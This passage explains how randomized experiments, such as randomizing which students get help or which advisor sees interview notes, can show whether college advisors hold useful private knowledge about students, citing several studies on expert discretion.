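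Schechtman and colleagues also examined the notes for three interventions that were far from significant. For two of them, the reasons were mainly administrative holds on registration, such as those for unpaid bills. For the third, adjusting the balance of courses, advisors gave much the same reasons as for the significant interventions. Detailed reasons in the notes therefore do not reliably predict which interventions will pass the test.

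### Randomizing the action

An experiment could separate the advisor's knowledge from the effect of the help. In the example with 200 students, the advisor could first name the 100 she would help. A coin flip for each of the 200 could then decide whether that student gets help.

| | Pass rate with help | Pass rate without help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students she would help | 63% | 45% | 18 points |
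| Students she would not help | 87% | 85% | 2 points |

Because the coin decides who gets help, the gains measure the effect of the help. The gain is 18 points for students the advisor would choose and 2 points for the others, which shows that she can identify students who benefit more, even though their records are the same. The experiment would need about 900 students to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and it would not reveal what she noticed. If her choices were not recorded before help was randomized, the experiment would show only the average gain of 10 points.

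*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) uses data from a similar experiment with cash grants for entrepreneurs, whom the community had also ranked. It estimates a rule that gives grants to entrepreneurs who are older than 29.5 and above the 71st percentile of the ranking. The inclusion of the ranking suggests that the community knew something about who would benefit, although a rule fitted to data can include a variable by chance.

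Colleges may be unwilling to withhold help from students who seem to need it. They could use a lottery when there are more of these students than places, but the lottery would also have to include some students the advisor would not have chosen.

Schechtman and colleagues suggest randomly assigning advisors to students. This would show whether some advisors get better results than others, but not whether private information explains the difference, since a better advisor may simply be more encouraging. The conference abstract of *Discretion in the Loop* reports that one advising style drew out more about students' lives and was associated with higher graduation rates. Random assignment would help show whether the advisors caused the higher rates.

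### Randomizing access to information

Researchers could instead randomize what the expert knows. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) sets out assumptions for estimating the effect of disclosing information to decision-makers. Different people can decide with and without the information, but the two groups must represent the same population, and their assignment must not depend on the case. Each decision must also depend only on what the person learned about that case.

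In advising, one advisor could interview every student, and a second could choose each student's intervention, seeing the interview notes for only a random half of the students. Any difference in outcomes between the halves, beyond chance, would then come from the use of the information in the notes. This design is better than comparing students who met their advisor with students whose advisor had only read their file, because the meeting itself might encourage a student.

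This measures the benefit of information as people actually use it, which may be much smaller than its potential benefit. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot study that randomized caseworkers' access to a tool for choosing job programs. The tool recommended the program with the best estimated effect for each person, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.
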